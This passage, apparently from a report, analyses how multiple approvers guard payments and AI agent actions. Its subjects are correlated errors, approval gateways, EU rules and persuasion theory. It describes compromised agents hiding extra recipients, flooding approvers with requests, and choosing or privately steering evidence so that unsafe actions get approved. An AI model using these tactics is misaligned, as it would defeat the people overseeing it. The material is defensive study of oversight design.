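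EU payment rules address this through "dynamic linking." Gervais explains that for remote electronic payments within the rules' scope, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. If the treasurer approves $20 million for one payee, nobody can use her code to send $21 million or to pay someone else.

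The rule covers one payer's consent and doesn't require a second person, so it complements multiple approval but doesn't replace it. It also can't stop a payment that was wrong from the start. In the forged-email fraud, the account number is already the fraudster's when the treasurer first sees it. Nothing changes between her approval and the payment, so her code remains valid.

Tying each approval to a specific action matters more with AI agents, because the agent that needs approval often also writes the request. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose that an approval protects an agent's action only if an attacker who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs. Typing "yes" in the agent's own chat window fails the first condition, since the agent may be able to write there too. Approving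 a whole session, or an action the agent describes in its own words, fails the second.

Their design, Agent Step-Up, puts a gateway between the agent and anything it could affect, such as a bank account or a mail server. The gateway runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control. An approval goes through five steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway the action it wants to take, with an explanation if it likes.
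2. The gateway turns the action into a standard description and computes a digest of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. The gateway writes an approval card from that description and shows it on the approver's phone. The card lists every recipient and the exact values the action will use. The agent's explanation sits in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
4. If the approver agrees, the phone signs a message that contains the fingerprint.
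5. The gateway carries out the description it stored, once. If the agent comes back with different details, the gateway refuses.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent asked to email a report to its user's boss. The agent has been compromised, and it adds a second recipient without mentioning this in its description. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers, and all of them approved the request when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read the gateway's card. Over a larger set of attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

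No people took part in these tests, so the figures don't show how often a treasurer would notice a hidden recipient. The results suggest that the source of the displayed text can decide the outcome, at least for an approver that reads every line. Moving the approval to a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own machine. An agent that sent a flood of requests still got a bad one past a simulated human approver 45 to 60 per cent of the time.

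Many existing tools for building agents offer less protection than this. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms to see whether an action could change after approval. Three prevented it, one partly prevented it, and four allowed it. None of the seven mechanisms where they could measure flooding limited the number of approval requests an agent could make in one run.

A trusted card would give the company limited protection against the forged bank details. The card would accurately show the fraudster's account number, because that is where the money would go. The design also checks whether a recipient is new, so the treasurer might learn something that the agent's summary left out. Honest suppliers also change banks, so a new account is only a reason to check further.

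A further problem is that all three approvers would read cards from the same gateway. Their phones sign the fingerprint but don't display the action it stands for, so each approver relies on the gateway to describe the action correctly. This makes the gateway a common mechanism in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Sharing the gateway is much better than sharing the agent's summary, because the gateway is simpler and persuasion can't change its descriptions, but an error in it could still mislead every approver at once.

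### The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification

The EU's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

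Where the law permits a stadium to use cameras that match visitors to photographs of banned fans, two members of staff would have to confirm a match before anyone turned the visitor away. The rule doesn't apply when a system only checks that someone is who they claim to be, as an airport passport gate does.

The Act also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself, because the exception must have a basis in law. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the second check where people most need it.

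Article 14(5) does not apply yet, so there is no record of how it works in practice. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for this class of system to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

The Act doesn't define "separately". Its preamble suggests that the two people may belong to the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. The Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result. An inspector could confirm from these logs that two people had responded, but not that either had looked carefully.

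Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) found that the draft EU AI Act addressed the competence of human overseers but offered little guidance on making their oversight effective. Laux argued that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. On that assumption, two competent overseers are not enough if the same cause can mislead both, even when neither sees the other's answer.

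Face recognition software searches the database for whoever looks most like the person on camera. If the right person isn't in the database, the best match may be a close lookalike, and two people comparing the same pair of pictures are likely to make the same mistake. A second verifier who checked something else, such as whether the man in the photograph was abroad that day, would add far more protection than one who compared the same pictures. The Act permits this but doesn't require it.

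### What official guidance asks of AI agents

Governments have so far been less specific about AI agents than the EU has been about face recognition. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance advises human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes it, and gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. ASD (2026), the Australian signals agency, repeated the advice in July for "high-impact or sensitive actions". One approver would satisfy either recommendation as worded.

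NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI and may eventually address when an agent's action should need approval from two people. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, includes single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses, but its only draft material is an outline for predictive AI, so agencies don't yet have NIST's view on this.

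*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives the clearest description of multi-reviewer approval. It sorts actions by risk. Agents can read data without approval, and a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, but customers can choose whether that means one reviewer, several reviewers, or approval through a separate channel, so multiple approvers are optional even for these actions.

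AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends using fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide which actions need review, because a model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent could be manipulated into calling a dangerous action safe. If no reviewer answers in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or fall back to a safe action, usually blocking the operation. It should also log each decision, who made it, and when.

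A reviewer can also approve a pattern of actions in advance, so that later ones go ahead without a new decision. AWS advises limiting each such permission to a specific command or resource, and either excluding high-risk actions or requiring regular reconfirmation for them. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers more generally to be sceptical of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check of someone's authority. With a standing permission, the three approvals for the $20 million payment would apply to similar invoices in general, and nobody would have made a decision about this particular one.

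Kodathala and colleagues differ from AWS on how much of the agent's explanation a reviewer should see. AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's chain of reasoning along with the proposed action, its data sources and its possible consequences, and it treats a request that shows only the action as a formality. Kodathala and colleagues keep the agent's explanation out of the decisive part of the card and collapse it by default. The reasoning can help a reviewer find an honest mistake, such as a misread invoice, but it is also the part of the file that a mistaken or compromised agent can make most persuasive. If the company stores a single copy for all reviewers, as the AWS guidance allows, they will all read the same argument.

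## The arithmetic of approvals that fail together

Approvers who read the same argument will sometimes make the same mistake, and a few shared mistakes are enough to remove most of the benefit of having several approvers. Suppose again that each of the company's three approvers wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad requests. All three would approve the same bad request 0.1 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 10 per cent of the time if they always made the same mistakes. Most real groups probably fall between these rates, and safety engineers, statisticians and philosophers have developed several ways to work out where a given group falls.

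### Putting a number on shared errors

Nuclear engineers began to model this problem in the 1970s, because one cause, such as a calibration mistake, can disable several safety devices at once. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables every component together, and the rest happen independently.

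Suppose that a fifth of each approver's errors have a shared cause, so β is 20 per cent. Each approver's 10 per cent error rate then consists of 2 per cent from the shared cause and 8 per cent from mistakes of their own. The chance that all three approve a bad request is about

0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08) ≈ 0.0205,

or 2.05 per cent, which is about twenty times the rate for independent errors. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so hiring more approvers hardly helps. A fourth approver would reduce the rate from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent, and no number of further approvers could bring it below 2 per cent. Reducing the shared part helps much more. If β fell to 5 per cent, three approvers would pass about 0.6 per cent of bad requests. But even a β of 1 per cent would double the rate that the company gets by multiplying.

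Engineers estimate β for machinery from expert judgment, checklists or failure records. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and the valves or switches that act on their signals. An older checklist gives 30 per cent for the worst arrangements. Rausand and Lundteigen say the scores in the IEC checklist seem a bit arbitrary and are not explained. These values also describe equipment, so the 20 per cent for the three approvers is only an illustration.

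The way engineers describe a shared cause may be more useful to the company than their numbers. They distinguish the root cause, which is whatever went wrong, from the coupling factor, which is the shared feature that exposes all the components to it. In the forged-email fraud, the email is the root cause and the file that carries its bank details to all three approvers is the coupling factor. Better email security addresses the root cause, while having the finance director telephone the supplier addresses the coupling factor, because a forgery can then reach the other two approvers without reaching her. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared procedures, staff, interface and location as coupling factors, and three colleagues who approve payments in the same software may well share all four.

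The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every approver. A forged invoice might deceive the accounts manager and the treasurer but not the finance director. Later models allow for this by assigning separate probabilities to two components failing together, three failing together, and so on, but they need more data.

Specialists in human error use a different method, which starts with one person's mistake and asks how likely the next person is to repeat it. The best-known version comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear power plants. An analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, according to how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a weight, *a*. If the second person would err with probability *k* when working independently,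 their chance of erring after the first person has erred is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*.

The table applies this to a second approver who would wrongly approve 10 per cent of bad requests when working independently. The last column extends it to three approvers, assuming the third depends on the second as the second does on the first.

| Level of dependence | Weight *a* | Chance that the second approver errs if the first has | Bad requests that all three approve |
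|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.229 | 0.5% |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

In the beta-factor example, a β of 20 per cent gives the second approver a 26 per cent chance of repeating the first one's error, which falls between moderate and high dependence.

When dependence is high, the second approver's skill makes little difference. Suppose the company replaced the treasurer with someone who, working independently, would wrongly approve one bad request in 1,000 instead of one in ten. Under high dependence, the treasurer's chance of repeating the accounts manager's error would fall only from 55 to 50 per cent. The company would gain more by making the treasurer's check less dependent on the accounts manager's.

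The weights look more precise than they are. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of the weights from an experiment in which students started up a simulated reactor, and the results for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 runs, and the same student performed both actions, so the experiment is weak evidence about two separate approvers. Dependence seemed lower when the two actions were in different parts of the control interface, which fits the idea that separate evidence reduces dependence.

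In a newer method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the analyst works out how one person's error changes the situation for the next person, and then estimates the next person's error rate in that situation. For example, the accounts manager's signature might lead the treasurer to assume that he has checked the bank details, and so to skip that check herself. This is harder than choosing an overall level from a list, but the company learns what to change.

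### Why separate judges still fail together

In the cases so far, the approvers' errors overlapped because something misled them all or because one approver influenced another. Errors can also overlap because some bad requests are harder to recognise than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Aircraft designers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the teams were independent, so that on any given input, one program's failure would give no information about whether another would fail. They showed that the programs would still fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, unless every input was equally difficult.

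In terms of approvals, let θ be the chance that a particular bad request deceives a randomly chosen approver. Two approvers who judge that request separately both approve it with probability θ². But the company doesn't know in advance which bad request it will receive, so it has to average θ² over all of them:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The square of the average is the result the multiplication rule gives. The variance measures how much bad requests differ in how hard they are to spot. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all bad requests are equally hard.

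The effect can be very large. Suppose that 90 per cent of bad requests are crude and deceive each approver 2 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are good forgeries and deceive each approver 82 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 10 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. But the chance that all three approve a bad request is

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055,

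or 5.5 per cent, which is 55 times the rate for independent errors. Nobody in this example has influenced anybody else. If the accounts manager approves a bad request, it is probably one of the good forgeries, because those account for 82 per cent of his errors. The treasurer therefore has a 68 per cent chance of approving it too, which is higher than the figure for high dependence in the THERP handbook. Even ten approvers would pass 1.4 per cent of bad requests, more than two approvers with independent errors would.

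The 5.5 per cent figure also holds only if bad requests arrive in a fixed mixture, as honest mistakes might. A fraudster who knows which forgeries are convincing will send only those, and about 55 per cent of them will get past all three approvers. The company could not predict this from the approvers' average error rate on past requests. An AI agent that had learned which requests get approved could produce the same result without intending fraud, and a requester that also selects the evidence could get an even larger share approved.

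Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much inputs vary in difficulty, so they used invented distributions. In one example, each program failed about twice in 10,000 runs, and five programs decided by majority vote. The vote would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently, but it reduced them by a factor of only about 100 when some inputs were harder than others.

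The best-known experimental test came a year later. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

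Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was correct on 99 per cent of the cases. If their failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

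About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, a program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. People who had never met made the same mistake because the problem itself, not the instructions, was easy to get wrong in that way. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

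The experiment is strong evidence that working separately does not make people's errors independent. It is weaker evidence about how much approvers' errors overlap, because writing a program is a different task from judging a payment. Most of the programmers were students with little work experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They also rejected the conclusion that using several programs is useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that any particular group will be reliable.

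Philosophers have found the same difficulty in jury theorems, which are mathematical results about when groups make better decisions than individuals. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the original theorem in 1785. It shows that if jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these two assumptions are hard to defend together. Jurors share evidence, so their errors are not independent even when we hold fixed whether the defendant is guilty. If we also hold fixed the evidence and everything else that affects all the jurors, independence becomes plausible, but we can no longer assume that each juror is probably right, because the evidence in this case may be misleading.

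A larger jury then does better on straightforward cases and worse on misleading ones. Eckhardt and Lee found the same thing for programs. If more than half of all programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding programs to a majority vote makes failure on that input more likely. The same applies to a company that lets any two of its three approvers authorise a payment. A good forgery deceives any one approver 82 per cent of the time and at least two of the three 91 per cent of the time, so a majority of three is a weaker barrier than a single approver against the requests the company should worry about most.

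### Choosing approvers with different weaknesses

The calculation changes if the forgeries that deceive one approver are easy for another to spot. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty. For two approvers, A and B, the chance that both approve a bad request becomes

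(A's average error rate) × (B's average error rate) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if requests that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the approvers fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose each of the three approvers is still vulnerable to a tenth of all bad requests, but to a different tenth. The accounts manager is poor at spotting false bank details, the treasurer at spotting inflated prices, and the finance director at spotting suppliers that don't exist. Each errs 82 per cent of the time on their own weak tenth and 2 per cent of the time on everything else, which averages 10 per cent. About 0.01 per cent of bad requests now get all three approvals, a tenth of the rate for independent errors. A fraudster who chose the most promising type of request would succeed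 about 0.03 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if all three approvers shared the same weak tenth.

A company is unlikely to achieve this. Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They think it more likely that people who use different methods will still find many of the same things difficult, though fewer than people who use the same method. Deliberate diversity would then reduce joint failures, but not make them as rare as multiplying the individual failure rates would imply. The reduction is still a good reason to choose a treasurer and an engineer over two treasurers.

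Diversity can also conflict with competence. An approver with unusual strengths but a much higher error rate may make the group worse, because she may still miss many of the requests that deceive her colleagues. If the candidates are equally competent and any one approver can block a request, Littlewood and Miller's results favour spreading the types of expertise evenly. With five approvers and three types, a split of two, two and one would be better than three, one and one. When two out of three approvals are enough, Littlewood and Miller found no simple best arrangement, and Littlewood and colleagues report that diversity can do harm.

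### The price of refusing good requests

Requiring all three approvers to agree also blocks more good requests. If each approver independently refuses 5 per cent of good requests, unanimity blocks 14.3 per cent of them, against 0.7 per cent when any two approvals are enough. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, analyses this kind of choice by comparing organisations where a project needs approval at every level with organisations where any one manager can accept it. Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

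Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is bad and the approvers' errors are independent. Over 100,000 requests, a unanimity rule would let through 0.1 bad payments on average, and a two-of-three rule would let through 2.8. But the unanimity rule would also refuse about 13,500 more good payments, or roughly 5,000 for each additional bad payment it stopped. If every bad payment costs the company $20 million, unanimity is worth having only if a false refusal costs less than about $4,000 on average. That may be true if a refusal means an afternoon of further checks, but not if it makes the machine tools arrive a month late.

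Dependence between the approvers changes this comparison, because a shared cause of error can make either rule fail. The table shows the percentage of bad requests that go ahead when each approver still wrongly approves 10 per cent of them.

| How the approvers' errors overlap | All three must approve | Any two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| A fifth of errors from a shared cause | 2.05% | 3.8% |
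| The same requests are hard for everyone | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| Different requests are hard for each approver | 0.01% | 1.1% |

If the approvers' errors are independent, requiring all three to approve lets through 1/28 as many bad requests as requiring two of three. If a fifth of the errors have a shared cause, it lets through about half as many. If the same requests are hard for every approver, requiring two of three is barely better than relying on a single approver.

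Three approvers with different weaknesses and a two-of-three rule would let through 1.1 per cent of bad requests and refuse 0.7 per cent of good ones. If all three had the same weaknesses, even a unanimity rule would let through 5.5 per cent of bad requests, and it would refuse 14.3 per cent of good ones. A company worried about false approvals may therefore gain more from changing who approves, or what they look at, than from requiring more signatures.

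False refusals can also have shared causes, such as a rumour that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. If a fifth of the approvers' false refusals have a shared cause, the two-of-three rule blocks 1.5 per cent of good requests instead of 0.7 per cent, which makes it somewhat less attractive. Requiring unanimity blocks 12.4 per cent instead of 14.3 per cent, because refusals that fall on the same request block one payment instead of several.

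### Listing who can fail together

A company that can't estimate these probabilities may still know which of its approvers rely on the same thing. That knowledge is enough for a method computer scientists use to design networks of machines. They list the failure sets, the groups of machines that could all fail at once, then look for a rule that works whichever listed group fails. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies the method to approvals. A rule is "safe" if it never allows a bad action, and "live" if it never blocks a good one.

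Suppose the company adds an outside auditor as a fourth approver. The accounts manager and the treasurer read the agent's file, while the finance director and the auditor check each payment by calling the supplier. A forged file could deceive both readers, and an impostor on the supplier's phone line could deceive both callers. If only one of these frauds happens at a time, there are two failure sets for false approvals, the two readers and the two callers.

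A rule that requires any two of the four approvers is not safe, because the two readers could approve a forged request. Requiring any three would be safe, but it could block a good payment. If the accounts manager and the finance director both refuse the payment because they have heard the same false rumour about the supplier, only two approvals are left. A better rule requires approval from at least one reader and at least one caller. Neither fraud can satisfy this rule, and the treasurer and the auditor can still approve the good payment.

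Zanolini lists false approvals and false refusals separately because they may have different causes. A rule can be both safe and live only if no group on the false-approval list, combined with any group on the false-refusal list, includes every approver. For example, if a rumour could make both callers refuse a good payment, only the two readers would approve it. A forged file would produce the same two approvals for a bad payment. No rule based only on who approved could distinguish the two cases, so the company would have to accept one of the errors or find another source of evidence.

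In tests with AI models as the approvers, Zanolini found that false approvals followed the evidence sources the models shared.

The method depends on the lists being accurate. If the supplier's telephone number in the company's records came from the forged email, all four approvers belong in one failure set, and the rule that seemed safe is unsafe. Drawing up the lists is still useful because someone has to ask where the telephone number came from, which they would not have to do if they simply assumed an error rate of 10 per cent.

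### How large a test would have to be

The company can measure directly how often approvers fail together by sending them planted bad requests and counting how many they all approve. Suppose it plants 300 and none gets past all three approvers. If the true rate of joint failure were 1 per cent, the company would still have about a 5 per cent chance of this result, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. It can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which is ten times the 0.1 per cent calculated with the multiplication rule.

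As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 planted requests. If exactly one of those requests was approved by every approver, the company would need about 4,700 instead. For 99 per cent confidence in the same 0.1 per cent limit, Littlewood and colleagues put the number at about 4,600 tests without a failure, or 46,000 to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Software can run thousands of cases without getting tired or noticing that they are tests, but at one planted request per working day, the company's approvers would need about 12 years to review 3,000.

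The company can't calculate how often both approvers will fail by measuring each one's failure rate separately and multiplying the rates, because that assumes the independence it is trying to establish. Littlewood and colleagues draw the same conclusion about software. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs do not necessarily make a system that fails once in a million runs, so someone has to measure how often they fail together.

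A smaller test can still reveal that the approvers are far from independent. An approver with a 10 per cent error rate would wrongly approve about 30 of 300 planted requests. If errors were independent, any two approvers would both wrongly approve about 3 of the same requests. If some requests were much harder than others, as in the example with the good forgeries, they would both approve about 20. The company could easily see from that difference that the figure of 0.1 per cent was wrong. A few hundred planted requests are enough to expose a badly designed set of approvals, though not to prove that a good one is as reliable as multiplication suggests.

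The planted requests also have to be as hard to detect as real bad requests. Suppose the company's security team writes 3,000 crude fakes, each with a 2 per cent chance of deceiving any one approver. If three approvers judged them independently, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that no fake got past all three. The company could report with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one bad request in 1,000 gets past all three, even though a fraudster with a good forgery would still succeed more than half the time.

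## What theory says about one persuader and several approvers

The calculations so far mostly took the approvers' error rates as given. But a requester that chooses which evidence the approvers see can raise those rates without lying. Economists call the theory of how this works Bayesian persuasion, because it assumes that the person being persuaded updates her beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule.

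### Persuading one approver with true evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. He can get the judge to convict 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows what he is trying to do.

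The same numbers fit the payment example. Suppose the company's AI agent handles urgent requests to pay suppliers who have just changed banks, and everyone knows that only 30 in 100 of these payments are safe. The treasurer approves a payment if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, which is the right standard if wrongly approving a payment is as bad as wrongly refusing one. With no evidence, she refuses them all. If the agent phoned every supplier and reported the answers, she would approve the 30 safe ones.

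An agent that wants approvals can get more of them by choosing a weaker test. Suppose it checks only whether the request came from the supplier's own email account. All 30 safe requests pass. So do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, or three-sevenths, because those fraudsters have broken into the supplier's mailbox. If *q* is the share of unsafe requests that pass, the chance that a request that passed is safe is

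0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*),

which is exactly 50 per cent when *q* is 3/7. The treasurer therefore approves 60 requests in 100, and half of them are fraudulent.

She makes no mistake by approving every request that passes. She decides correctly 70 times in 100 (30 safe payments approved and 40 unsafe ones refused), which is as often as if she ignored the agent and refused everything. The evidence therefore makes her decisions no more accurate, but it gains the requester 60 approvals.

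The only limit Bayes' rule puts on the requester is that the treasurer's beliefs must average 30 per cent, her initial confidence. Here she is 50 per cent confident in 60 cases and certain of fraud in the other 40, and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. The requester can't raise her average confidence, but it can make her confidence reach her standard as often as possible without ever exceeding it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is common. When a persuader has chosen the evidence well, an approver who refuses is usually certain of her decision, while one who approves is only just willing to.

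### What more approvers, higher standards and private checks add

Suppose nine colleagues join the treasurer, all with the same initial belief, standard and evidence, and all ten must approve. Each concludes that a request that passed is 50 per cent likely to be safe, so they all approve it. They let through 43 per cent of unsafe payments, as the treasurer did alone. Anyone who multiplied ten error rates of three-sevenths would have expected about one in 4,800.

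Now suppose that one of the ten approvers needs to be 90 per cent sure that a payment is safe, because she considers a false approval nine times as bad as a false refusal. The agent's test can then pass only 4.8 per cent of unsafe payments, down from 43 per cent. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, prove more generally that if the approvers would all agree once they knew the facts, a requester who needs everyone's consent does exactly as well as if it faced only the strictest of them.

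The higher standard causes no false refusals here, because the requester responds with better evidence and all the safe payments still go through. This is a much better result than in the earlier calculations, where unanimity blocked one good payment in seven. But it requires the strict approver to have a veto. Under a two-of-three rule, the agent could ignore her and persuade the other two.

The number of approvers matters when they have information that the requester doesn't control. Suppose that each of three approvers applies the 50 per cent standard and runs her own private check, which catches half of unsafe payments and never raises a false alarm. Each refuses if her check catches something. If the checks miss independently, at most 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5 per cent, of unsafe payments can get past all three, whatever evidence the agent presents.

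One such check would achieve nothing. If only the treasurer decides, the agent can switch to a weaker test, which six-sevenths of unsafe payments pass. Her check catches half of those, so she still approves three-sevenths of all unsafe payments, and a payment she approves is still only 50 per cent likely to be safe. The agent's weaker test exactly cancels the benefit of her check. The same thing happens if three approvers all run the same check.

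Approvers who rely on one another's checks also let the requesting agent present weaker evidence. Suppose one of the three approvers must be 90 per cent sure that a payment is safe, and counts on her two colleagues' checks as well as her own. The agent adjusts its test in response, and 4.8 per cent of unsafe payments go ahead, the same share as if nobody had made any checks. If she insists on being 90 per cent sure from the agent's evidence and her own check alone, the share falls to 1.2 per cent. It is therefore safer for each approver to decide as though nobody else will check.

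| Approvers, all of whom must agree | Unsafe payments that go ahead | All payments that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One, who needs to be 50% sure | 43% | 60% |
| Ten with the same standard and evidence | 43% | 60% |
| Any number, the strictest of whom needs to be 90% sure | 4.8% | 33% |
| Three who need to be 50% sure, each with a separate check | 12.5% | 39% |
| The same three, except that one needs to be 90% sure without counting on the others' checks | 1.2% | 31% |

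### Choosing whom to persuade first

Approvers often care about different things, and studying a file takes time. A requester can exploit both facts by choosing who sees the full report. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) analyses a sponsor who does this to get a proposal through a committee.

Suppose an approver gains as much from a good purchase as she loses from a bad one, and the effort of reading the full report is equivalent to a quarter of that amount. She will then read it only if she thinks the purchase has between a 25 and a 75 per cent chance of suiting her. She refuses without reading if she thinks the chance is lower, and signs without reading if she thinks it is higher.

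Suppose 40 per cent of proposed purchases suit the accounts manager and 30 per cent suit the treasurer, and everything that suits her also suits him. If both read the report, 30 per cent of proposals go ahead. So the agent gives the report only to the accounts manager. When he approves a purchase, the treasurer can work out that it has a 75 per cent chance (30/40) of suiting her too. She signs without reading, and 40 per cent of proposals go ahead. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

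The accounts manager's signature persuades the treasurer only because she knows he might have refused. If he wanted new machinery so much that he signed every request without reading it, she would learn nothing from his approval, and the agent would have to convince her directly. The most useful first approver for the agent is therefore someone known to be careful. The method also fails if the two approvers' interests are unrelated, because his approval is then no evidence that the request serves her interests.

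Adding an approver can make approval more likely. Suppose that half of all managers read the report on each proposal and approve the same 40 per cent of proposals, while the other half don't read it and refuse unless a colleague has read it and approved. One manager chosen at random approves 20 per cent of proposals. Two chosen at random, who must both agree, approve 30 per cent, because a pair is more likely to include someone who reads the report.

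Bardhi and Guo reach the opposite conclusion, that an extra approver never helps the requester. They attribute the difference to their assumption that reading takes no effort. That assumption suits an approver who has hours for each request. Caillaud and Tirole assume that reading does take effort, which suits an approver with dozens of requests to clear in a morning.

Even when reading the evidence takes no effort, a requester may gain by informing some approvers better than others. Bardhi and Guo consider approvers with related but different concerns, each of whom receives evidence only about their own. In one of their examples, three approvers each need to be about 98 per cent sure before they approve. The requester's best plan is to tell the strictest approver the whole truth about her concern. The other two then rely on her to stop most of the bad projects, and they approve 61 and 64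 per cent of the projects that are bad for them.

In Bardhi and Guo's model, the order in which the requester approaches the approvers makes no difference if all of them must agree. An approver's decision matters only if all the others approve, so she already reasons as if they had and learns nothing new from seeing their signatures. This result assumes perfectly rational approvers who learn everything from the requester, so hiding earlier signatures may still help in a real office.

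### When only some of the approvals are needed

A persuader can get approval much more easily under a k-of-n rule than under a unanimity rule. Bardhi and Guo show that if the requester can advise each approver privately, a k-of-n rule lets it get practically every action approved, safe or not.

Suppose that any two of three approvals are enough. For 99 per cent of requests, the agent advises all three people to approve. For the remaining 1 per cent, it advises exactly two to approve if the action is safe and exactly one if it is unsafe. Each approver reasons that her vote matters only if exactly one of her colleagues approves. If she was advised to approve, that happens only when the action is safe, so she approves. If she was advised to refuse, it happens only when the action is unsafe, so she refuses. Everyone therefore follows the advice, and 99 per cent of unsafe actions go ahead.

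Few treasurers think like this, and one who asked how often the agent's advice was right would not be persuaded, because the agent recommends almost everything and its recommendation leaves the chance that the action is safe at about 30 per cent. The scheme also fails if the approvers compare notes, because they would see that the agent had told all three to approve, as it nearly always does. Letting approvers see what the requester told their colleagues is an easy defence against private persuasion, although it doesn't make their evidence more independent.

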